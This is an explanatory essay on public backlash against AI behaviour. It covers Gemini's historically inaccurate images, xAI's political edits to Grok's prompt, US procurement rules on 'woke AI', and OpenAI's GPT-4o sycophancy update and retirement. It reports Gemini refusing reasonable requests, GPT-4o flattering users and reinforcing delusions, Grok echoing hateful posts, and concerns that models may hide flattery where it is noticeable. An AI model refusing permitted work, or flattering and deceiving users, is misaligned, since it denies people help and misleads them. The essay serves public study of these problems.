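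Prompt rewriting would explain many of Gemini's pictures, but Raghavan didn't say whether Gemini did this. He mentioned only "tuning", which could also mean further training. The Decoder wrote only that Google "appears to" use a mechanism like OpenAI's.

Many conservatives also accused Google of acting out of bias against white people. Google confirmed that Gemini had drawn inaccurate pictures and refused reasonable requests, but Raghavan denied that the company had wanted it to refuse to depict any particular group. Albergotti also believed that nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman, and thought the company had been in a hurry and had failed in its attempt to reduce bias.

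John Carmack, a well-known software developer, argued that companies should publish the instructions and filters that control their models. Publishing them would have shown whether Gemini was rewriting prompts and helped people tell whether Google had made a mistake or was carrying out a policy they disliked.

### The criticism Google was trying to answer

Before Gemini, critics had the opposite complaint, because image generators from OpenAI and other companies drew mostly white people in professional jobs and put Black people in stereotypical roles. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which models drew doctors as men and nurses as women, or drew white people when asked for someone "attractive" and people of color when asked for someone "poor".

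Models learn these associations from their training images, and a company can't easily remove them from so much data. Several researchers therefore tried adding a request for diversity to the prompt. Jack Krawczyk, who led Google's Gemini product, said the company designed its image generation to reflect its users around the world and took "representation and bias seriously". The earlier criticism almost certainly influenced that design, which helped produce the images that drew the next complaints.

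Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang, two members of the Factuality Tax team, had found earlier that diversity instructions can overcorrect and replace a stereotype with its opposite.

### Measuring the cost in accuracy

The Factuality Tax study measured how much such instructions reduced historical accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o list historical events and the groups who took part in them, then used Wikipedia to determine the participants' race or sex. This produced 756 test items, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93 percent correct.

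The researchers then asked two image models, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, to draw each group with and without added wording such as "from diverse racial groups". A program sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders, and the researchers compared the results with the historical record.

Wan and colleagues report that the added wording increased the gap between depicted and actual diversity by 181.66 percent on average, and reduced accuracy by 11.03 percent. The first figure averages DALL-E 3's results for race and gender, and is high mainly because the gap for gender roughly quadrupled from a small base. The gap for race grew by about 57 percent.

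Without any request for diversity, DALL-E 3's pictures showed on average about 1.3 more racial groups than had really taken part. With that request added, they showed about 2.1 more, and the model's accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 64.9 percent to about 56.5 percent.

The gender results are harder to trust. For one of the two wordings, the paper gives DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion identical scores on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The program that sorted the faces can also make mistakes.

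DALL-E 3 was often wrong about history even when nobody asked it for diversity, so Google could not have guaranteed accurate pictures just by removing its tuning. A better fix in the study was to have a language model look up who took part and add those facts to the prompt, which raised accuracy on race to about 69 percent even with the request for diversity still there. Telling the language model to think step by step, without looking anything up, worked less well. It could correctly conclude that only men had taken part in an event and then outline how to change that in the image.

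Much of the conflict between diversity and accuracy therefore came from applying one instruction to every request. A system that checks the historical facts first can still draw a range of people when the user hasn't asked for anyone in particular.

### The complaints people shared and the one they didn't

Hardly anyone argued that Gemini should draw Black men in Nazi-like uniforms when asked for German soldiers from 1943, or that it should refuse to draw a white family when it would draw a Black one. Google admitted both faults within two days.

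People could check these complaints without agreeing about politics. They could compare the pictures of soldiers with the historical record, and test for unequal refusals by changing one word in a request. Accuracy can also depend on how often something is shown. A few thousand Indian volunteers served in the German army, so a picture of an Indian soldier in German uniform isn't necessarily wrong, but a generator that put one in every picture of German soldiers would be misleading.

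The public was much more divided over what Gemini should draw when a request doesn't specify race or sex. Krawczyk promised to fix the historical pictures but said of the effort to make images reflect Google's users, "We will continue to do this for open-ended prompts." Some of those who called Gemini "woke" saw that policy as part of the problem.

Suppose, with invented figures, that women are 40 percent of surgeons in a user's country and 25 percent worldwide, but appear in 10 percent of the pictures of surgeons used to train an image generator. If the developer left the model alone, 100 requests for "a surgeon" could produce 10 women. The developer could instead aim for 25 to match the world, 40 to match the user's country, or 50 to avoid suggesting that the job belongs to either sex. People can reasonably defend any of these numbers, and neither the critics who objected to too many white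 men nor those who objected to Gemini had chosen one.

Raghavan's rule about when to show a range of people has the same gap, because it doesn't specify how wide the range should be. Users also can't judge the range from one picture, since a picture of a male surgeon isn't wrong by itself.

### Grok pulled in both directions

Musk had the same complaint about his own company's chatbot as he had about Gemini. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that Grok had frustrated him and his supporters since its 2023 launch with answers they considered too "woke". In June 2025, a user on X objected when Grok said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

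In early July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt. The new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that some users soon complained of a tilt to the right. Grok had told one person that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

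Grok's antisemitic posts, including the praise of Hitler, followed on July 8. xAI said an update the night before had accidentally restored old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. According to Engadget, the company ran experiments and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to echo hateful posts when it should have refused.

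If xAI was right to blame older lines in the prompt, the new instruction about politically incorrect claims may not have caused the antisemitic posts. The company removed that instruction after the scandal but restored a similar permission on July 15, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had thought the permission was dangerous on its own. But xAI was investigating itself, and one of the older lines it blamed was fairly similar to the new instruction.

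The New York Times tested how such instructions affected Grok's politics. Its reporters used xAI's programming interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

By July 11, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May prompt declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

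This is good evidence that xAI's instructions affected Grok's politics, because the reporters could change the prompt while leaving other things alone. The shift to the left on social issues also suggests that a system prompt is a clumsy way to give a chatbot a consistent ideology. But 41 questions is a small sample, and a chatbot's answers can vary between attempts.

The Times also tested a business version of Grok, which lacked these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The instructions therefore probably caused the public version's slant. However, resembling other chatbots doesn't prove that a chatbot is neutral, since they could all lean the same way.

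### When the owner complains

Musk could embarrass Google over Gemini, but he had more direct influence over changes to Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July 2025 that it was unclear whether Musk was driving xAI's changes. The Decoder later reported, based on the Times's analysis, that xAI had made some of them in direct response to his complaints.

An owner's complaint shows what one person wants, and the owner's power to act on it doesn't make it better evidence of what the public wants. Musk's complaints are easy to mistake for public opinion because he made them on a social network he owns, often in reply to users who agreed with him. xAI could treat such an exchange as public demand even if most of Grok's users had no objection to the original answer.

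There is still a case for letting owners decide. Newspapers have long had owners with political views, and readers who dislike one paper can buy another. A divided public might be better served by several chatbots with different outlooks than by one that tries to please everybody. But people need to know what they are choosing, and xAI described Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". xAI partly addressed this after the July scandal by publishing Grok's new system prompt, as Carmack had urged companies to do.

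Choice is a weaker defense when the question has a factual answer. Which side's political attacks have killed more people doesn't depend on whether the answer annoys a chatbot's owner. If a company changes a well-supported answer because the owner dislikes it, the new answer is as misleading as Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers.

The public had less influence over Grok's politics than over its praise of Hitler. xAI paused Grok's replies on the day of the antisemitic posts, but complaints about a tilt to the right didn't prevent further changes in that direction three days later.

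### From viral pictures to federal contracts

The office of Senator Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, also wrote to Google about Gemini's pictures, asking whether the company would commit to putting factual accuracy ahead of ideological viewpoints when training future models.

On July 23, 2025, about two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that cited a model's false pictures of the pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), doesn't name Google or mention the posts about Hitler.

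The order attributes the pictures to a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). Google said it had failed to make exceptions to a reasonable aim. If Google was right, the remedy is to add the exceptions, while the order's explanation suggests abandoning the aim. The order also lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, which could cover pictures of a dog walker as well as pictures of the Founding Fathers. The order therefore took a side in a dispute that the outcry had left open.

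Federal agencies may now buy only language models developed according to two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* forbids manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

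The order doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public. But Axios (2025) pointed out that the government is the technology industry's biggest buyer, so companies would have to consider the administration's wishes when deciding on content.

The order barely covers image generators, the kind of product that inspired it. Its requirements apply to models that generate text. In a memo, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to extend the guidance on documentation to image generators only "where practicable" (Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

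Officials then had to turn the principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, published two drafts and a final clause in 2026. The law firms Fox Rothschild (2026) and Jenner & Block described changes in the drafts, as did Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, covered the final version. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains that department's own clause. The treatment of ideology changed repeatedly:

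| Date | Document | Treatment of ideology | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | Names DEI as a dogma that models must not favor | Federal Register |
| December 2025 | Budget office memo | Repeats the principle without naming DEI | Vought |
| March 2026 | First GSA draft | Names DEI again; requires "commercial efforts" to comply | Fox Rothschild; Jenner & Block |
| May 2026 | Energy Department clause | Default answers must not favor any party, ideology or viewpoint | Department of Energy |
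| June 2026 | Second GSA draft | Removes DEI; contractors must ensure compliance | Crowell & Moring; Jenner & Block |
| October 2026 | Final GSA clause | Removes the ban on building in ideological judgments; requires "reasonable efforts" at accuracy | Will |

Contractors objected to the June draft of the GSA's AI contract clause in more than 75 comments. Some called the "unbiased AI principles" vague, and one trade coalition wrote that contractors generally couldn't guarantee a model's neutrality (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

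The government still intends to police ideology. Under the final clause, it may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The executive order remains in force, and the Pentagon issued guidance supporting both principles in October (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

How much these rules accomplish depends on who enforces them. Hickok (2026) objected in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the budget office's memo relied on companies to evaluate their own models and required changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined a coalition that told the office Grok was neither objective nor neutral. The coalition cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust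 deniers' arguments. As of March, agencies were still using Grok widely, including on a military platform open to more than three million people.

Hickok was a party to that complaint, and agencies may have had other reasons for keeping Grok. Still, the administration cited Gemini's mistakes to justify a new rule, then kept expanding its use of Grok, which had been at least as far from neutral.

### When an outcry yields a usable rule

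The Energy Department's clause comes closest to a rule that people with different politics could apply. A model's answers must be neutral unless the user asks for a particular perspective, much as Raghavan wanted Gemini to show a range of people unless the user asked for a specific kind. Where feasible, contractors must check this with *prompt-pair* tests, which make the same request twice and change only one detail. A tester could ask for a speech praising a Republican senator, then for one praising a Democrat with a similar record. If the chatbot writes only one, Republicans and Democrats can both see that it treated the requests differently.

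An outcry is most likely to lead to a usable rule when the people involved can agree on a check like this, even if they agree on nothing else. Complaints about Gemini's false history and unequal refusals meet that condition, and so do some complaints about political bias, because people can disagree about the senators and still agree that a chatbot should treat them alike.

Equal treatment is a poor guide when the evidence is lopsided. A chatbot that always called political violence equally deadly on both sides would look balanced but would be wrong if one side had killed far more people. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality but has no rule for which should prevail when an accurate answer looks partisan. The GSA's final clause puts more weight on accuracy, so contractors at least have evidence to consult.

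Such evidence can't determine how many of a hundred imaginary surgeons should be women. The developer has to choose, and some people will object to any choice. It can at least tell users what its default is and let them change it, so that someone who dislikes the result can get a different picture without a public protest.

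## Did the correction reach the cause? The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Gemini's critics wanted different things from Google, but the people who complained about ChatGPT in late April 2025 mostly agreed about what was wrong. An update to GPT-4o had made the chatbot praise almost anything its users told it. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong. That account makes it easier than in the other cases to tell whether the company fixed the cause or only the part that people had noticed.

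### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery started right away. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI watched the reaction for two days before changing the system prompt on Sunday night. According to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new prompts. In those versions, the old prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

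The rollback began on Monday. Fortune reported that Altman announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users soon. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account on May 2.

The public protest held OpenAI to a rule already in its Model Spec, that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". OpenAI's release checks had not tested whether the model followed this rule.

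### How approval can outweigh honesty

OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one updated model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, improvements to memory, and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

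Suppose, with invented figures, that the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.60, while a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.30 and 0.80. If the developer adds the thumbs score at a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.76. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.00 to 0.95.

Several small changes together can have the same effect. At a weight of 0.2, the thumbs score cuts the honest answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.10. Suppose the memory and data changes each cut it by a further 0.06. The honest answer stays ahead with any two of the three changes, but with all three the flattering answer wins by 0.02. A developer who tested each change alone would have seen the honest answer win every time.

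Another weakness of thumbs feedback is that people usually give it before acting on the answer. Someone who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant can click thumbs-up immediately and find out a year later that it wasn't.

The thumbs signal is the most likely cause, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without that signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

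Later research makes the suspicion about memory more plausible. Memory systems typically extract facts from old conversations and give them to the model in new ones. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that when models received summaries of the old conversations instead, sycophancy fell to 45 percent of its previous rate on a science test and 57 percent on a moral one. This suggests that the way a chatbot remembers its users can affect how much it flatters them, though it doesn't show what happened in April.

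### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as chatbots mirroring their users and users coming to rely on them emotionally, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, made the same criticism in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) and wondered what such a test would have shown.

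The A/B test was misleading. Engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. When OpenAI tested these on some users, a version called HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

But the developers had just trained the model on what users liked, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked it. If the training had made the model flattering, the flattery would probably have looked like an improvement in the test. Choosing the most popular of several candidates may have made this worse by favoring the one that flattered people most.

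Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed it informally but left it out of their test reports.

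OpenAI gave the trial results more weight than its testers' unease, which Willison considered the biggest mistake. Spot checks are meant to find faults that the metrics miss, so good metrics were a poor reason to dismiss them. OpenAI can't hold back every update that strikes a few employees as slightly odd, but it could have delayed this one and tested for the specific thing its staff were worried about.

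### What the rollback restored

OpenAI replaced HH with an update from late March, known inside the company as GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Users had noticed the problem before HH. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes warnings from an anonymous X account called Near, followed by about ten days of growing complaints that rose steeply after the update. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, Goedecke wrote that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for this "for months".

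The chatbot that users got back differed slightly from the March version because OpenAI had also adjusted its system prompt. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the testing of its next main model, acknowledges that changing a prompt has a more limited effect than changing a model's training.

OpenAI had also been training GPT-4o on users' preferences before it added the thumbs signal. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that an internal shift toward user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. A passage of the article quoted by ziyunli says that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that the company trained the model on their choices. Versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked them, so engineers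 kept using the method for later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

If that account is right, HH strengthened a tendency that years of data about users' tastes could already have produced, and withdrawing HH left the earlier tendency in place. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, and some users had mental health crises while talking to it during those months.

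### The promises and the record

OpenAI made about a dozen promises in its two statements. The public record is clearer for some of them than for others:

| Promise | What has happened since | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 | OpenAI |
| Let behavior problems block a launch | By November 2025, OpenAI's review before release also covered emotional reliance, delusions and mania | OpenAI |
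| Explain even subtle updates | OpenAI documented an October 2025 update to GPT-5, but outside testers still found large changes under an unchanged model name | OpenAI; *LLM Spirals of Delusion* |
| Let users choose among personalities | By late 2025, users could pick options such as "candid" or "quirky" | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | OpenAI set a target for daily users in October 2025 and called for more use of user signals in December | Hill and Valentino-DeVries; Schechner and colleagues |

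The promise about blocking launches is the most important and the hardest to verify, because the public may never hear about a model that OpenAI held back for flattering people. The new tests make such a decision easier to defend inside the company, since staff can now cite test results as well as their own impressions, but managers can still overrule the tests, as they overruled the spot checks.

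There is more reason to doubt the promise about long-term satisfaction. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. Daily use is a poor measure of whether people are better off, because flattery can increase it.

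In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. His memo told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, these signals included the one-click feedback that had caused trouble in April, and Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now benefit from the feedback.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word. In the invented example, a thumbs score with a weight of 0.2 does no damage by itself, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The damage depends on whether another signal is strong enough to outweigh users' taste for praise, and outsiders can judge that only by measuring the models.

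### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

For GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, OpenAI did change the training. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling those of real users, and used the scores as a reward signal. This strengthened the check on sycophancy, which had been too weak in April.

OpenAI then tested its models on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad reply. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, while GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI also examined a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

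These are large improvements, and the second result is especially useful because it comes from ordinary use. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, so the training partly guaranteed a good result on a similar score. If the scoring misses some kinds of flattery, the training could have failed to reduce them and the test would not show it. OpenAI also didn't explain how a score of 0.145 translates into flattering replies.

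### What outsiders have found

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with conversations designed to go badly. The researchers wrote or borrowed 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. Another AI model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. The researchers used each opening message with both models, in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window and through the programming interface (API) that developers use, which made 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply for good behavior, such as pushing back, and bad behavior, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

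In the chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. Because the average counts strong flattery more heavily than mild flattery, fewer replies may have contained flattery than it suggests. The graders also agreed with each other only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. Even with these limitations, the results indicate that GPT-5 was far from free of sycophancy.

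The study also found that results depended on where and when the researchers tested. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the chat window, although OpenAI presents the two as essentially the same model. For GPT-5, the researchers compared their own API tests from early October with another group's from mid-August. Bad behavior was about ten times as common as good in August, but by October good behavior was more common by a similar margin.

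OpenAI said its October 3 update reduced inadequate replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, so the reversal may reflect a real repair. If so, OpenAI deserves credit, but GPT-5 was much worse in such conversations at launch than the October figures suggest.

*When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested four models on a less extreme situation, a practice in dementia care that could involve deceiving patients. Its five prompts put increasing pressure on the model to approve. Answers earned up to seven points for things such as mentioning the risks of deception and suggesting honest alternatives. GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 without pressure to 4.0 under the most pressure. The other three models ended lower, between 0.2 and 3.2, but even with GPT-5, a caregiver who pressed hard enough would get considerably worse advice.

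*FIGS* (2026) covers newer models and longer conversations. It tests each model on 390 scenarios that could elicit sycophancy and 110 that check whether it still supports users when they deserve it. With an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 percent of the sycophancy scenarios. With a prompt to put accuracy first, it failed only 3.1 percent, but its failure rate on the other scenarios rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. It had become too reluctant to agree with people who were right or to comfort people who needed it. All eight models in the study became worse in this respect.

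Deciding when a model should agree is therefore much harder than telling it to be less agreeable. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in 2025, when users protested against GPT-4o's flattery and later against the model's removal.

Sycophancy across the industry doesn't seem to have fallen much. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared many companies' models by release date and found that every model gave users more reasons for their view than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, and scores have risen slightly since 2024, though the rise could easily be chance. OpenAI's models could still have improved, because the trend includes every company. But if developers in general had learned from the April 2025 backlash to stop flattering people, the scores should have dropped.

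Part of the disagreement among these results comes from the word "sycophancy", which covers several behaviors. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests separately whether a model abandons a correct answer when someone argues with it, whether it repeats the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image too carefully. A company could fix one of these problems and leave the others. Users disagree too. In September 2026, some complained that ChatGPT's flattery was as bad as ever, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* described a reporter's five attempts to provoke it, and the results suggested otherwise.

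### How much of the fault is gone

OpenAI deserves credit for its speed. Microsoft's support forum had received complaints about a hostile chatbot more than two months before the company acted, while OpenAI decided within a weekend to withdraw the update. OpenAI also investigated the training and published its findings. The protest probably improved later models too. OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the main lesson staff took from the update was that they needed those tests urgently.

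The rollback removed only the most obvious flattery. It brought back a version that OpenAI's chief executive had described as too sycophantic, and OpenAI took more than three months to replace it with a model trained to flatter less. GPT-4o then stayed available to people who preferred it until OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026, when 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it each day, according to Fortune (2026).

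GPT-5's training came much closer to addressing the cause. OpenAI kept training on what users liked but added a signal that opposed flattery, and both its own tests and the Princeton-led comparison in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found a substantial improvement. Developers probably shouldn't eliminate the influence of users' approval, because when a prompt pushed the models in *FIGS* toward accuracy, they treated people who deserved support badly. But OpenAI has to maintain the balance in every new model, and it still has commercial reasons to favor approval.

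Some of the improvement could also be flattery becoming harder to recognize. Adler told Goldman that a company can tell its model not to be sycophantic but "instead teach it 'don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious.'" One way to detect this, used in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), is to describe the same personal conflict to a chatbot twice, once from each side. If the chatbot tells both people that they did nothing wrong, it is probably siding with whoever is asking, even if both answers sound calm and reasonable.

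Ordinary users can rarely make that comparison, because they see only the answer the model gives to their own side. They may also find it hard to notice flattery that develops gradually. In *FIGS*, 94 percent of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply.

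## Whose judgment prevails? The campaign to keep GPT-4o

ChatGPT users complained in April 2025 that GPT-4o flattered them, but many objected that August when OpenAI took it away. On August 7, the company made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch livestream, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Some users were grieving, including a student who told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to press coverage quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026).

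Within days Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. He also said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

### From reversal to retirement

In late September, some users noticed that another model was replying in their emotional conversations even though they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that this was a safety measure. A new petition asked OpenAI to stop, but the company didn't.

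On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it had brought the model back because "a subset of Plus and Pro users" (its paying subscribers) needed time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that it had since given users of newer models controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement didn't mention the lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o manipulated people's emotions in long conversations, though they gave OpenAI another reason to retire it.

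The protest was larger this time. Wu found that posts under the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the February retirement. A petition begun in April 2025 passed 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule. About two weeks later, on February 28, more than 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its headquarters.

The campaigners gradually asked for less, as 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes. They first wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT. Then they asked OpenAI to publish its weights so others could run it. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group added that OpenAI should at least promise not to delete the model. Anthropic had already promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. By October 11, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and OpenAI had not responded.

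The coalition wanted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. That appears to be the version OpenAI restored after the April protest, even though Altman had already called it too flattering.

The campaign delayed GPT-4o's removal, but OpenAI decided when the delay would end. The size of the protest can't explain why the company gave way in August but not in February. In August it had removed the model abruptly, and many subscribers disliked the replacement. By February it believed its newer models could satisfy them, had given about two weeks' notice, and faced more lawsuits.

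### What the 0.1 percent measures

Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1 percent could mean about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. Campaigners objected to the percentage because free users couldn't select GPT-4o, and paying users had to keep switching back to it manually after ChatGPT moved them to GPT-5.

The first objection could make a large difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of daily users pay for ChatGPT and only they can choose GPT-4o. If 0.1 percent of all daily users choose it, that is 2 percent of those who can choose it.

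Many people also use whichever model they are given. Willison (2025) quotes Altman's figures on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Before GPT-5, only 7 percent of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1 percent of free users used one on a given day. Willison concluded that few people had ever switched from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's wide use in July 2025 and its small share in January are therefore both weak evidence of whether people preferred it. The 0.1 percent figure does show that few people wanted it enough to select it every day.

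### What the campaigners said they had lost

Lai collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts on X that used the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. About 6 percent did both. One person had used GPT-4o as a "partner in my creative business" and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

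Lai also wanted to know why private disappointment had become a campaign about rights, and used a computer to search the posts for language about losing a choice and for appeals to users' rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 percent appealed to rights, compared with 14.9 percent of the others. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely than other posts to express grief or betrayal.

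Much of this link comes from 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", about half of which appealed to rights. Another 41 posts said explicitly, in milder language, that OpenAI had removed a choice. They appealed to rights no more often than posts that didn't say this. Being forced may have made people think about their rights, or the angriest people may have used both kinds of language. Lai treats the result as suggestive.

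If users mainly objected to losing their choice of model, a company could respond with longer notice or a temporary option to keep the old model, without agreeing that the old model was better.

Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29 percent mentioned users' rights, and 28 percent said nothing else could adequately replace it. Of the posts that made a demand, 46 percent called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent asked for access to GPT-4o. Only about 1 percent asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

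These percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked only its classification of reasons, comparing it with one human reader's on 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement. The classification of demands still needs a similar check, so the small lead of demands for accountability over demands for access may not be real.

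### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

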